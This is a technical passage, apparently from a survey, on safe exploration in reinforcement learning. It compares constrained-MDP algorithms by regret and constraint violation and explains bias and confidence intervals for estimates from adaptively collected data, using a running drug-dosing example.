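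Suppose the default action has an average reward of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each default round then adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so it could use up 0.45 of the budget, and the learner must play the default nine times before its first experiment. The same calculation works for costs. If the baseline costs 0.14 per round and the tolerance is 20%, the allowance is 0.168 and each baseline round saves 0.028. An untried action might cost 1, which is 0.832 above the allowance, so the learner must play 30 baseline rounds before its first experiment.

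The confidence bounds hold for all rounds and all visit counts at once, so they remain valid even though earlier results influence how often the learner tries each action.

Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm obeys the rule in every round and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

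after $n$ rounds, where $L$ grows only logarithmically. The first term is the regret of UCB without the rule, and the second is the price of caution. A simpler plan would be to play the default until the budget could absorb UCB's worst-case regret. That multiplies the regret bound by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example, instead of adding a term. Some price is unavoidable: any algorithm that obeys the rule on average has regret of at least order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in some problem, even if the rule applies only to the final total. Not knowing the default action's average reward hardly matters, as it only changes a factor of 6 in the detailed bound to 7.

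Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to several steps. They could not apply it to the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. The allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time. They therefore compare the expected rewards of the policies that the learner runs with those of the baseline:

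$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_r(\pi_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,J_r(\pi_b)\quad\text{for every episode } k.$$

To check a policy it has not run, the learner estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from its visit counts. It then works backwards from the last step, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty at each step, to get a lower bound on $J_r(\pi)$.

With episodes of fixed length, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The problem is harder in a system that never resets, because an experiment may leave the system in a bad state from which even the baseline performs poorly and does not rebuild the budget. In this setting, the bound on the time spent with the baseline grows with the square root of the total time.

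Garcelon and colleagues tested the version without resets on an inventory problem with 70,000 steps and 100 repetitions. It never broke the rule, while the standard algorithm often did early on. The tested version reassessed all past policies whenever the model improved. This gives a better estimate of the budget but, they note, invalidates their proof of the regret bound.

### Giving new policies the benefit of the doubt

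A CMDP's cost limit is absolute, and a learner may start without any policy that meets it. The OptCMDP algorithm of Efroni and colleagues is designed for this case. Before each episode, it replaces every unknown cost with a lower confidence bound and every unknown reward with an upper one. It then searches over all policies and all plausible transition probabilities for the highest reward within the limit. This search is still a linear program, with a variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state.

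Underestimating costs ensures that the best policy within the true limit is always among the candidates. If the learner picks another policy, that policy's estimated reward is at least as high, and running it either achieves that reward or provides data that correct the estimates. With high probability, both the regret and the total excess over the limit grow no faster than $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithms. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, uses a single estimated model and a smaller linear program. Its bounds grow at the same rate but have a much larger constant term.

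In the drug example, suppose that $N$ trials determine an action's average cost to within $\sqrt{18/N}$, which is about right for 95% confidence over 100,000 rounds. The strong action costs 0.5, and the limit is 0.35. The lower bound on its cost stays within the limit for about 800 trials, because $0.5-\sqrt{18/800}=0.35$. Those trials exceed the limit by an expected 0.15 each, or 120 in total.

### One episode with pessimistic costs

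Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, keep the optimism about reward but overestimate costs. Their OptPess-LP algorithm starts with a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$, meaning one whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the limit $\ell$. An episode has five steps:

1. Count the visits $N_h(s,a)$ to each state-action pair at each step, and estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the observed averages.
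2. Raise every estimated cost by $(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N_h(s,a)}$, where $Z$ is a logarithmic term. This covers the errors in the costs and in the transition probabilities.
3. Raise every estimated reward by the same amount plus $\frac{4H(1+HS)}{\ell-c_0}\sqrt{Z/N_h(s,a)}$. The extra part compensates for good policies that the raised costs rule out.
4. Calculate the cost of $\pi_0$ in the estimated model with the raised costs. If it is at least $(\ell+c_0)/2$, run $\pi_0$.
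5. Otherwise, solve the linear program for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most $\ell$, and run it.

When the confidence intervals hold, the raised cost is an upper bound on the true cost of every policy at once. The search therefore cannot find a policy that appears to meet the cost limit only because its cost was underestimated by chance.

The drug example shows how cautious this is. With the usual behavior policy as $\pi_0$, $c_0=0.14$, and 100,000 planned rounds at 95% confidence, $Z$ is about 18. If the observed rates match the true ones, the learner runs $\pi_0$ for about 10,400 rounds before it tries anything else. By then, the raised costs are 0.19 for the mild action and 0.76 for the strong one, so the learner may take the strong action at most 28% of the time. That share rises slowly to a little over 50% by round 100,000, compared with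 62.5% under the best policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no episode's policy has an expected cost above the limit. The leading term of the regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\ell-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

The paper that introduced OptPess-LP reports no experiments. When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues implemented the algorithm in *DOPE* (2021), its regret grew linearly for a very long time because it chose the baseline policy for long stretches.

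Bura and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE, raises the costs in a similar way but also searches over plausible transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does. This second source of optimism encourages exploration. DOPE has the same guarantee of zero violation, and its regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. They report that it easily outperformed the earlier algorithms in simulations.

Both regret bounds are informative only over extremely long runs. In a 20-step task on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where $\ell-c_0=1$, regret can never exceed 20 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the OptPess-LP bound falls below this trivial level after 10 billion episodes, and the DOPE bound after 400 million. The safety guarantee, however, applies from the first episode.

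### When violations cancel

With and without offsets between episodes, the total violation over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{cancelling: }\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-\ell\big)\Big]_+\qquad\text{non-cancelling: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-\ell\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. If the cost is alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the limit for 1,000 episodes, the cancelling violation is 0 and the non-cancelling violation is 50.

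The $\sqrt K$ bounds for OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus apply to non-cancelling violation. Efroni and colleagues also analyze two algorithms that need less computation and avoid the constrained linear program. Like the game of Le and colleagues, these adjust a weight on the cost after each episode. For these algorithms, the $\sqrt K$ bounds cover only cancelling violation, and Efroni and colleagues believe this is not just a weakness of the proof.

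The drug example confirms this for one of the two, OptDual-CMDP. As in that game, it switches between "always strong" and "always mild", and its average reward can approach the optimum only if it picks "always strong" about 62.5% of the time. The cancelling violation is then 0, but about 625 of every 1,000 episodes exceed the limit by 0.15 each. The non-cancelling violation is therefore about 94 after 1,000 episodes, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

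The same applies to a second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, and its cancelling violation stays below a constant however long it runs. It also picks a single action in each state, so in the drug example it would exceed the limit in well over half of all episodes in the long run. On the 20-step grid, this bound is at least 200 billion, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. That is as much as the total violation from 10 billion episodes that each exceed the limit by the largest possible amount.

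### What the learner must know

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation, because it has to choose its first policy before it has any data. Suppose there are two actions, one with cost 0 and one with cost 1, and the learner does not know which is which. If it picks the first action with probability $x$, the expected cost is $x$ in one case and $1-x$ in the other. One of these is at least 0.5, above the limit of 0.35. The learner has to know which policy is safe, not just that some policy has cost 0, since that is true in both cases.

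That policy also needs some slack to leave room for experimenting. The length of OptPess-LP's initial baseline phase grows with the inverse square of the slack. If the limit in the drug example were 0.15 instead of 0.35, the phase would last more than 4 million rounds. OptPess-LP and DOPE also take the safe policy's exact cost as an input, although Liu and her co-authors describe a way to relax this requirement.

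Slack can affect how many samples a learner needs even when collecting data carries no risk. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2026) study a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. If the final policy may slightly exceed the limit, their bound on the number of samples does not depend on the slack. If the policy must stay within the limit, they prove that the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the number required.

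A simulator also makes it easier to reuse data. In *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs*, Tian, Yang and Szepesvári collect new data only at intervals and use importance sampling to evaluate the policies in between. Each update changes the policy only a little, so they can choose an interval that keeps every episode's importance weight below a fixed bound. Their final policy satisfies the cost limit exactly with high probability, but the learner must be able to restart the simulator from any state it has already visited.

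### Safety in each episode without a known safe policy

If no safe policy is known, the next best guarantee is a non-cancelling violation that hardly grows. FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues that adjusts a weight on the cost, achieves this. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$. It also rewards randomness in the policy and pulls the weight towards zero, which damps the switching between extremes seen in the drug example. The user does not need to know a safe policy but must know how much slack some safe policy has.

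With high probability, FlexDOME's non-cancelling violation grows at most logarithmically, while its regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order $K^{5/6}$. For a million episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. The violation bound also includes an initial phase in which each episode's violation is bounded only by its largest possible value. The length of this phase grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the horizon, and for five-step episodes that power is about 2 million.

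The experiments used five-step episodes, 20 states and five random seeds. FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero in each episode, while the two comparison algorithms oscillated and their total violations kept growing. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ to make the algorithm less conservative. In the proof, the margin and the largest errors shrink at the same rate, so the margin covers the errors only if its constant is large enough. So the theorem does not explain the good results with the reduced margin.

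Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, allow the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the costs come from a fixed distribution. Their method handles very large state spaces if the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Regret and violation are both at most of order $K^{3/4}$, but the violation measure lets episodes under the cost limit offset episodes over it. They note that Kitamura and colleagues achieved zero violation in 2025 for linear systems with fixed rewards, again by assuming a known safe policy.

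All the bounds in this table are proven to hold with high probability. They include only the dependence on the number of episodes $K$, without logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Required knowledge about safe policies | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | One exists | Non-cancelling, $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptDual-CMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | A constant that depends on the slack | Cancelling, $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
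| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | The cost of a strictly safe policy | Cancelling, constant | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | $\sqrt K$ |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | $\sqrt K$ |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | The slack | Non-cancelling, nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$ |
| Linear CMDPs with changing rewards (Yu and colleagues) | One exists with slack | Cancelling, $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |

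### Limiting exploration costs with neural networks

Most of these algorithms rely on visit counts, which are of little use for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Practical methods for such systems train neural networks on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026) identify two reasons these methods exceed cost limits: they explore without regard to cost, and their networks tend to underestimate future costs.

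Their algorithm, COX-Q, addresses both problems. It explores by shifting the policy's actions towards options that look promising but uncertain. When the direction that raises the reward also raises the cost, COX-Q adjusts the shift to resolve the conflict. It also adapts the maximum size of the shift to control violations during exploration. To counter underestimated costs, its networks predict several quantiles of the future cost instead of only the average, and COX-Q leaves some of these quantiles out of its estimate. It also uses the quantile predictions to estimate how uncertain the networks are, and this guides the exploration.

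The evidence for COX-Q comes from experiments on robots with speed limits, navigation and autonomous driving. Li and colleagues report that it learned from relatively little data, kept the cost of data collection under control and was competitive on safety when they tested the final policies. The reported costs were measured on particular tasks and do not provide an upper bound on the next policy's cost like the one OptPess-LP and DOPE calculate before every episode.

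## 2018 to 2024: What adaptive data collection does to estimates and confidence intervals

Data that an online learner collects adaptively can distort an estimated cost and the confidence interval around it. Statisticians first studied these effects in bandits, where each episode is a single decision. They mostly considered rewards, but their results carry over to costs with the signs reversed.

### Two trials of one action

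Suppose an action has a cost of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A collector tries it once, then repeats it in the second round if the first cost was 0 and switches to a different action if it was 1.

| First cost | Second cost | Probability | Average observed cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Not tried | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |

The expected average is 0.625, although the true cost is 0.5. If the collector instead repeats the action only after a cost of 1, perhaps to investigate what went wrong, the expected average is 0.375. A second trial tends to pull the average back towards 0.5 after an extreme first result. The cautious collector runs a second trial only after a low cost, which leaves high first results uncorrected, so the average tends to overstate the true cost. Repeating the action only after a high cost has the opposite effect.

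Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that most bandit algorithms behave like the cautious collector. Their theorem first requires that an algorithm that picks an action would still pick it if that action's average reward so far were higher and everything else were the same. It also requires that when the algorithm does not pick an action, that action's past results do not affect which other action it picks. This second condition is unnecessary when there are only two actions. Under these conditions, the average observed reward of every action is too low in expectation, unless how often it is picked does not depend on its results. For costs, the averages are too high.

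The bias can be small. Suppose a learner tries the mild and the strong drug once each, then gives the third patient whichever drug had the lower cost, with ties going to the mild one. The formula of Nie and colleagues gives expected average costs of 0.1225 for the mild drug and 0.5125 for the strong one, compared with true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact expression for the bias. If $\hat c$ is the average observed cost of an action, $c$ its true cost and $N$ its visit count, then

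$$\mathbb E[\hat c]-c=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat c,N)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

The bias formula follows because the expected total cost of an action is $c\,\mathbb E[N]$, even when $N$ depends on the results. For the cautious collector, the covariance is −0.1875 and the expected count is 1.5, so the bias is +0.125.

The bias can change direction when the results also determine when the experiment stops. Suppose a tester gives the strong drug to patients one at a time and stops at the first one without a side effect. The expected average cost is 0.307, which is within the limit of 0.35 even though the true cost is 0.5. Reporting whichever action had the lowest observed cost also makes the estimate too low. Shin and colleagues prove that lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best action, overstates on average the reward of the action it reports, although its sampling rule tends to lower the estimate.

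### Weighting by the logged propensities

Importance weights can remove this bias if every action keeps a positive propensity. Suppose the cautious collector always repeats the action after a cost of 0 and repeats it with probability 0.05 after a cost of 1. The estimator divides each observed cost by the action's propensity in that round, counts a round without the action as 0, and averages over the two rounds.

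The second term has expected value 0.5 after a first cost of 0, and also after a first cost of 1, where the calculation is $0.05\times0.5\times20=0.5$. The estimate is therefore correct on average. It equals 0 with probability 25%, 0.5 with probability 73.75%, and 10.5 with probability 1.25%, so its variance is about 1.31, compared with 0.125 for two fixed trials.

If the collector never repeats the action after a cost of 1, weighting does not remove the bias. The second term is then always 0 when the first cost is 1, so the expected estimate is 0.375. The weighted estimate understates the expected cost by as much as the plain average overstates it.

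### Martingales

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Let $H_{t-1}$ be all the data from before round $t$. The behavior policy $b_t$ may depend on these data in any way, but it is fixed by the time the round begins. If $X_t$ is the weighted cost in round $t$, then

$$\mathbb E[X_t\mid H_{t-1}]=\sum_a b_t(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b_t(a)}\,c(a)=J_c(\pi).$$

Each weighted cost $X_t$ has expected value $J_c(\pi)$ given all earlier data, so the average of these costs does too. The running total of the errors, $M_n=\sum_{t\le n}(X_t-J_c(\pi))$, is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the standard example. The gambler can choose each stake based on past results, but no way of choosing stakes makes the game favorable. Similarly, choosing each behavior policy based on past data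 does not bias the average.

The plain average is outside this argument because it divides by the visit count, which is random and depends on the costs.

Several tools for fixed logs still work in this form. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for martingales, so the 15,000 logged rounds in the drug example are still enough if neither action's propensity ever falls below 10% and the number of rounds is fixed in advance. An analyst can also still choose a candidate policy on one part of the log and test it on the rest, provided the test rounds all come later. If the candidate depends only on the first fifth of the log, each later weighted cost is still an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost.

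In *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, Lee and Ma (2024) fit a new model for the doubly robust estimator in every round, using only data from earlier rounds, instead of splitting the log as usual.

The collector also has to record the propensities while collecting the data. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* explains that if the policy changes after every round, each version produces only one record, so nobody can estimate the propensities afterwards.

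### When normal approximations fail

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. Many intervals, including those from the t-test, assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple experiment where this assumption fails. The outcomes of two actions are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half of the experiment, the collector picks each action half the time. In the second half, the collector has a 90% chance of picking the action with the higher average so far.

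For a given action, the variance of a weighted outcome in the second half is either $1/0.9\approx1.1$ or $1/0.1=10$, depending on chance results in the first half. The estimate therefore comes from a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which is not normal. Collecting more data does not make it normal. Hadad and colleagues simulated a million rounds a million times, and the distribution of the estimate was still not normal.

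The plain average fails differently, because its bias shrinks at the same rate as its standard error. Over $T$ rounds the bias is about $-0.27/\sqrt T$, a little under a fifth of a typical standard error, so the interval stays off-center however long the experiment runs.

The weighted estimate is approximately normal only if its variance is predictable before the experiment starts. More precisely, the sum of the terms' variances, each conditional on the past, must have a ratio to its expected value that approaches 1. In the two-trial example, this sum is 0.5 if the first cost is 0 and 10 if it is 1, so it can't be predicted in advance. Shrinking propensities make the problem worse because the weights grow without limit and a few rounds can dominate the total.

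The usual estimate can fail to be normally distributed even when propensities stay above a fixed minimum. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows this for the difference between two actions' average rewards, with propensities kept between two fixed bounds. When one action is better, a standard algorithm eventually settles on it, and the estimate's distribution approaches normal as data accumulate. When the two are equally good, chance determines which one the algorithm favors, so its propensities do not settle on a predictable value and the estimate stays non-normal however much data is collected.

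Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. At any sample size, the normal approximation is poor for some small differences. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 95% intervals missed the true difference more than 5% of the time when the difference was small compared with the noise. Near-ties also matter for cost limits, for instance when a learner switches between two doses with similar results.

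Their remedy applies when data arrive in large batches and the policy changes only between batches. Within a batch, the propensities are fixed, so the difference between the two averages is roughly normal given the past. The method divides each batch's difference by its own standard error and then combines the results:

$$Z=\frac1{\sqrt T}\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\frac{N_{t,0}N_{t,1}}{n\sigma^2}}\,\big(\hat\Delta_t-\Delta\big).$$

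Here $T$ is the number of batches, $n$ the size of each, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcomes, $N_{t,0}$ and $N_{t,1}$ the visit counts in batch $t$, and $\hat\Delta_t$ the observed difference. Each term is roughly standard normal whatever the propensities were, so $Z$ is too. The method still works if both actions' averages drift, as long as the difference between them stays constant.

### Adaptive weighting

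Hadad and colleagues make the variance predictable without batches. Let $e_t$ be the propensity of an action in round $t$, $c_t$ the observed cost, and $\hat m_t$ a prediction of the action's cost from earlier rounds. Their estimator is

$$\hat c=\frac{\sum_t h_t\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t},\qquad \hat\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{e_t}\,(c_t-\hat m_t),$$

where $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the doubly robust score and the additional weight $h_t$ may depend on the past. With a good prediction, the variance of a score is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so its contribution to the total is proportional to $h_t^2/e_t$. Choosing $h_t=\sqrt{e_t}$ makes every contribution equal, and the total is then known in advance.

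Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias because that sum is random. The table below compares the estimators in the two-trial example, with a 5% chance of repeating the action after a cost of 1. The last row uses $h_t=\sqrt{e_t}$ and a prediction of 0.

| Data and estimator | Expected value | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two fixed trials, plain average | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
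| Adaptive, plain average | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive, propensity weights | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Adaptive, doubly robust with a perfect prediction | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Adaptive, adaptive weights | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Among the adaptive rows, the plain average has the smallest error. Adaptive weights are useful because they give a valid confidence interval in large samples.

This result requires that the effective number of observations grow without limit, that the total variance become predictable, and that no small group of rounds dominate the sum. It also requires that either the predictions converge to the true cost or the propensities converge to some value. For weights like $\sqrt{e_t}$, Hadad and colleagues prove that the first three conditions hold if the propensity in round $t$ is at least a constant times $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1.

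The cautious operator who halves the strong drug's propensity after every side effect, here starting from 10%, breaks this rule. Side effects occur in at least 10% of rounds, so the expected propensity shrinks by at least 5% per round. The expected propensities therefore add up to at most $0.1+0.095+0.090+\dots$, which is no more than 2. Even after a million rounds, the log will contain fewer than two strong doses on average, too few for any weighting to give a reliable estimate.

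Weights proportional to $e_t$ would reduce the variance further, but setting them correctly requires knowing future propensities. Hadad and colleagues therefore approximate them by averaging two forecasts, one in which the action remains the favorite and one in which its propensity falls as fast as the floor allows.

They tested both schemes with three actions and up to 100,000 rounds, repeating each simulation 100,000 times. The collector used Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the current probability that it is the best, and kept every propensity above $\tfrac13t^{-0.7}$. In three separate settings, the actions' average rewards were equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart. Normal intervals with adaptive weights covered the true value about as often as they should, even though the worst action appeared only about 50 times in the longest runs with the largest gaps. Intervals around the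 plain average missed the true value far too often when the gaps were small or zero.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 25 observations per batch, tests with adaptive weights gave too many false positives below about 300 observations, and the batch method was more reliable. From 500 observations on, the adaptively weighted tests had the correct false positive rate and were slightly better at detecting real differences.

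Real decisions also depend on context, such as a patient's age. A behavior policy may then choose the target policy's action with tiny probability for some patients and large probability for others. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, extend adaptive weighting to this case and show that the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples under certain conditions. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) takes a related approach, stabilizing the doubly robust estimator with an estimate of how variable each round's score is. It computes this estimate from earlier rounds, reweighted by the ratio of the current behavior policy to the earlier ones. In experiments on 57 public data sets, its intervals had correct coverage, while those from earlier methods did not.

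### Checking the interval more than once

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data, at a time fixed in advance. If an experimenter recomputes the interval on all the data so far after each of five equal batches of independent data, at least one of the five intervals misses the true value about 14% of the time. With 20 looks, this rises to about 25%, and with unlimited looks it approaches 100%. Someone who checks a cost estimate every week and approves the policy the first time its upper bound falls below the limit therefore has a much weaker guarantee than 95%.

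A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. It therefore remains valid under any stopping rule that uses only past data. The standard construction uses a bound on martingales called Ville's inequality. For example, the inequality implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays a fair game and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 dollars would have more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

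To apply this to costs, suppose the weighted costs lie between 0 and $W$, and let $S_n=\sum_{t\le n}(J_c(\pi)-X_t)$. For every positive number $\lambda$, the quantity $\exp(\lambda S_n-\lambda^2W^2n/8)$ starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so it behaves like the gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavorable game. If the estimate is far too low, $S_n$ is large and the fortune becomes huge, which Ville's inequality makes unlikely. Averaging over many values of $\lambda$ gives the following bound, which holds for all $n$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

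$$J_c(\pi)\le\hat J_n+\frac Wn\sqrt{2\Big(\frac n4+\rho\Big)\ln\Big(1+\frac1{2\delta}\sqrt{\frac{n/4+\rho}{\rho}}\Big)}.$$

The constant $\rho$ determines the sample size at which the bound is tightest, and the user must fix it in advance.

In the drug example, certifying the target policy from on-policy data with $\rho=29$ takes about 770 rounds instead of 600, but the tester may check the results after every patient. With importance-weighted costs of up to 5 and a larger $\rho$, it takes about 19,300 rounds instead of 15,000.

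Confidence sequences are also valid for the plain average of one action's costs because, like the bounds in Conservative Bandits, they hold for every visit count at once. The average is still biased, but the interval is wide enough to allow for the bias.

Hadad and colleagues compared normal intervals that use adaptive weights with confidence sequences for the plain average, and recommended them for different purposes. The normal intervals are narrower, but they hold only approximately, at a sample size fixed in advance, and require known propensities that shrink slowly. The confidence sequences allow any rule for picking actions, including deterministic ones such as UCB, but they require a known range or variance bound for the outcomes and were often wide in the simulations.

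### Error bounds for finite samples

Most results on adaptive weighting describe what happens as the sample grows. Lee and Ma give a bound on the mean squared error that holds for any number of rounds. Let $\rho_t$ now be the importance weight in round $t$, $\hat m_t$ the predicted cost of the action taken, and $c$ its true expected cost. The doubly robust estimate satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat J-J_c(\pi))^2\big]\le\frac1n\Big(v^2+\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\rho_t^2(\hat m_t-c)^2\big]\Big),$$

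where $v^2/n$ is the variance with perfect predictions. The second term is the price of imperfect predictions, and errors count most where the weights are large. In the two-trial example with a prediction of 0, the bound is 1.44 and the actual error 1.31.

Based on the formula, the learner predicts the cost of every action before each round and afterwards incurs a penalty equal to the squared error times the squared weight. This is a standard online learning problem, and some algorithms guarantee a total penalty not much worse than that of the best fixed prediction. For finitely many contexts and actions, Lee and Ma use gradient descent, which adjusts the prediction a little after each observation. If no weight exceeds $B$, the extra term then shrinks in proportion to $B^2/\sqrt n$. In the drug example, where $B=5$, this term is about $212/\sqrt n$ with their constants. It takes about 107,000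 rounds to drop below $v^2=0.65$, the value for a behavior policy that always gives the strong drug 10% of the time.

Predicting a constant 0.5 is much simpler and works almost as well here. Costs are either 0 or 1, so this prediction is always wrong by exactly 0.5, and the expression in parentheses equals a quarter of the average squared weight, whatever the true side-effect rates are. If an adaptive collector keeps both propensities at 10% or more, the expression is at most 0.694, close to the 0.65 of a perfect model.

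One can turn this into a confidence bound with Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance of a martingale's steps as well as their range. With this prediction, a single score can fall at most 3 below the true cost, so certifying the target policy at 95% confidence takes

$$n=\frac{2\ln(20)\,(0.694+3\times0.05/3)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}800$$

rounds, compared with 15,000 for Hoeffding's inequality. The calculation needs no independent rounds and no estimated variance. It does need a floor under the propensities and a sample size fixed in advance.

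Lee and Ma also prove that no estimator can improve on $v^2/n$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case over similar problems. Their proof assumes that every behavior policy stays within a fixed factor of some policy chosen in advance, which excludes algorithms that eventually stop taking an action. The upper bound with gradient descent similarly requires a limit on the weights.

### Choosing a policy from an adaptive log

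*Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* proves how hard it is to choose a good policy when the only assurance is that every propensity in round $t$ is at least $g_t$. In the worst case, the expected reward of the chosen policy falls short of the best candidate's by at least an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\sum_{t=1}^Tg_t}},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of candidates. The sum of the floors takes the place of the sample size. With a constant floor, halving the loss takes four times as much data. With a floor of $t^{-0.7}$, it takes about 100 times as much. If the floor shrinks faster than $1/t$, the sum stays finite, and no amount of data guarantees a nearly optimal policy.

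The same work gives an algorithm that reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors. It weights each round's doubly robust score in proportion to $g_t$ and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. Unlike the weights for confidence intervals, these weights are the same for every candidate policy and do not depend on the data. If $g_t$ is unknown but shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, equal weights achieve the same rate.

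The guarantee covers the expected reward of the chosen policy but not a cost limit. One could reserve the last part of the log to test the cost, but an adaptive collector's propensities for the actions it has come to avoid are smallest in those rounds.

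## 2021 to 2024: Evaluation guarantees for adaptively collected episodes

In an episode with several steps, an early action determines which states the system reaches later. Adaptive collection therefore changes both how often each action appears in the log and which states the log contains. Madhow and colleagues study how this affects the simplest estimator, which builds a model of the system from visit counts.

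### A tape for every state and action

Let $N_h(s,a)$ be the number of episodes that contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The plug-in estimator works as follows:

1. Estimate each transition probability and each cost by its average over those $N_h(s,a)$ visits.
2. Start in the initial state and apply the target policy to the estimated model, one step at a time. This gives an estimated probability $\hat q_h^\pi(s,a)$ for every state-action pair at every step.
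3. Add up the estimated costs, weighted by these probabilities: $\hat J_c(\pi)=\sum_{h,s,a}\hat q_h^\pi(s,a)\,\hat c_h(s,a)$.

The estimator needs no propensities, so the collector may be a doctor whose choices nobody can express as probabilities.

The difficulty is that the visit counts depend on the outcomes. To handle this, Madhow and colleagues imagine that each combination of step, state and action has its own tape, filled with independent draws of the next state before the first episode begins. The tapes can hold costs too. Whenever the collector takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the system reads the next entry on that tape. The resulting log has the same distribution as a real one, but now the collector controls only how far each tape advances. (Shin and colleagues had used the same idea for bandits.)

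In the two-trial example, the cautious collector reads the second entry only if the first is 0. The average of one entry and the average of two entries are both averages of independent draws, and the collector determines only which one is logged. A bound that holds for both averages at once therefore holds for the logged one. With $n$ episodes, a visit count can take $n$ positive values. If the bound for each value fails with probability at most $\delta/n$, all $n$ bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

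### The price of an unknown visit count

With this argument, the error bounds contain $\ln(HSAn/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(HSA/\delta)$. For a horizon of $H=10$, $S=20$ states, $A=4$ actions, $n=10{,}000$ episodes and an error probability of $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm rises from 9.7 to 18.9. The intervals become about 40% wider, since $\sqrt{18.9/9.7}\approx1.40$, and reaching a given width takes almost twice as much data.

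In a small system, covering every possible visit count increases the required number of rounds by a larger factor. Suppose the strong drug makes up a tenth of the log and the observed side-effect rates are 0.1 and 0.5. The plug-in estimate for the 50–50 target policy is then 0.30, and certifying that the policy meets the limit of 0.35 requires the margins of error for the two rates to add up to at most 0.10. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3,300 rounds if the visit counts do not depend on the outcomes, and about 11,600 if the guarantee must cover every possible count.

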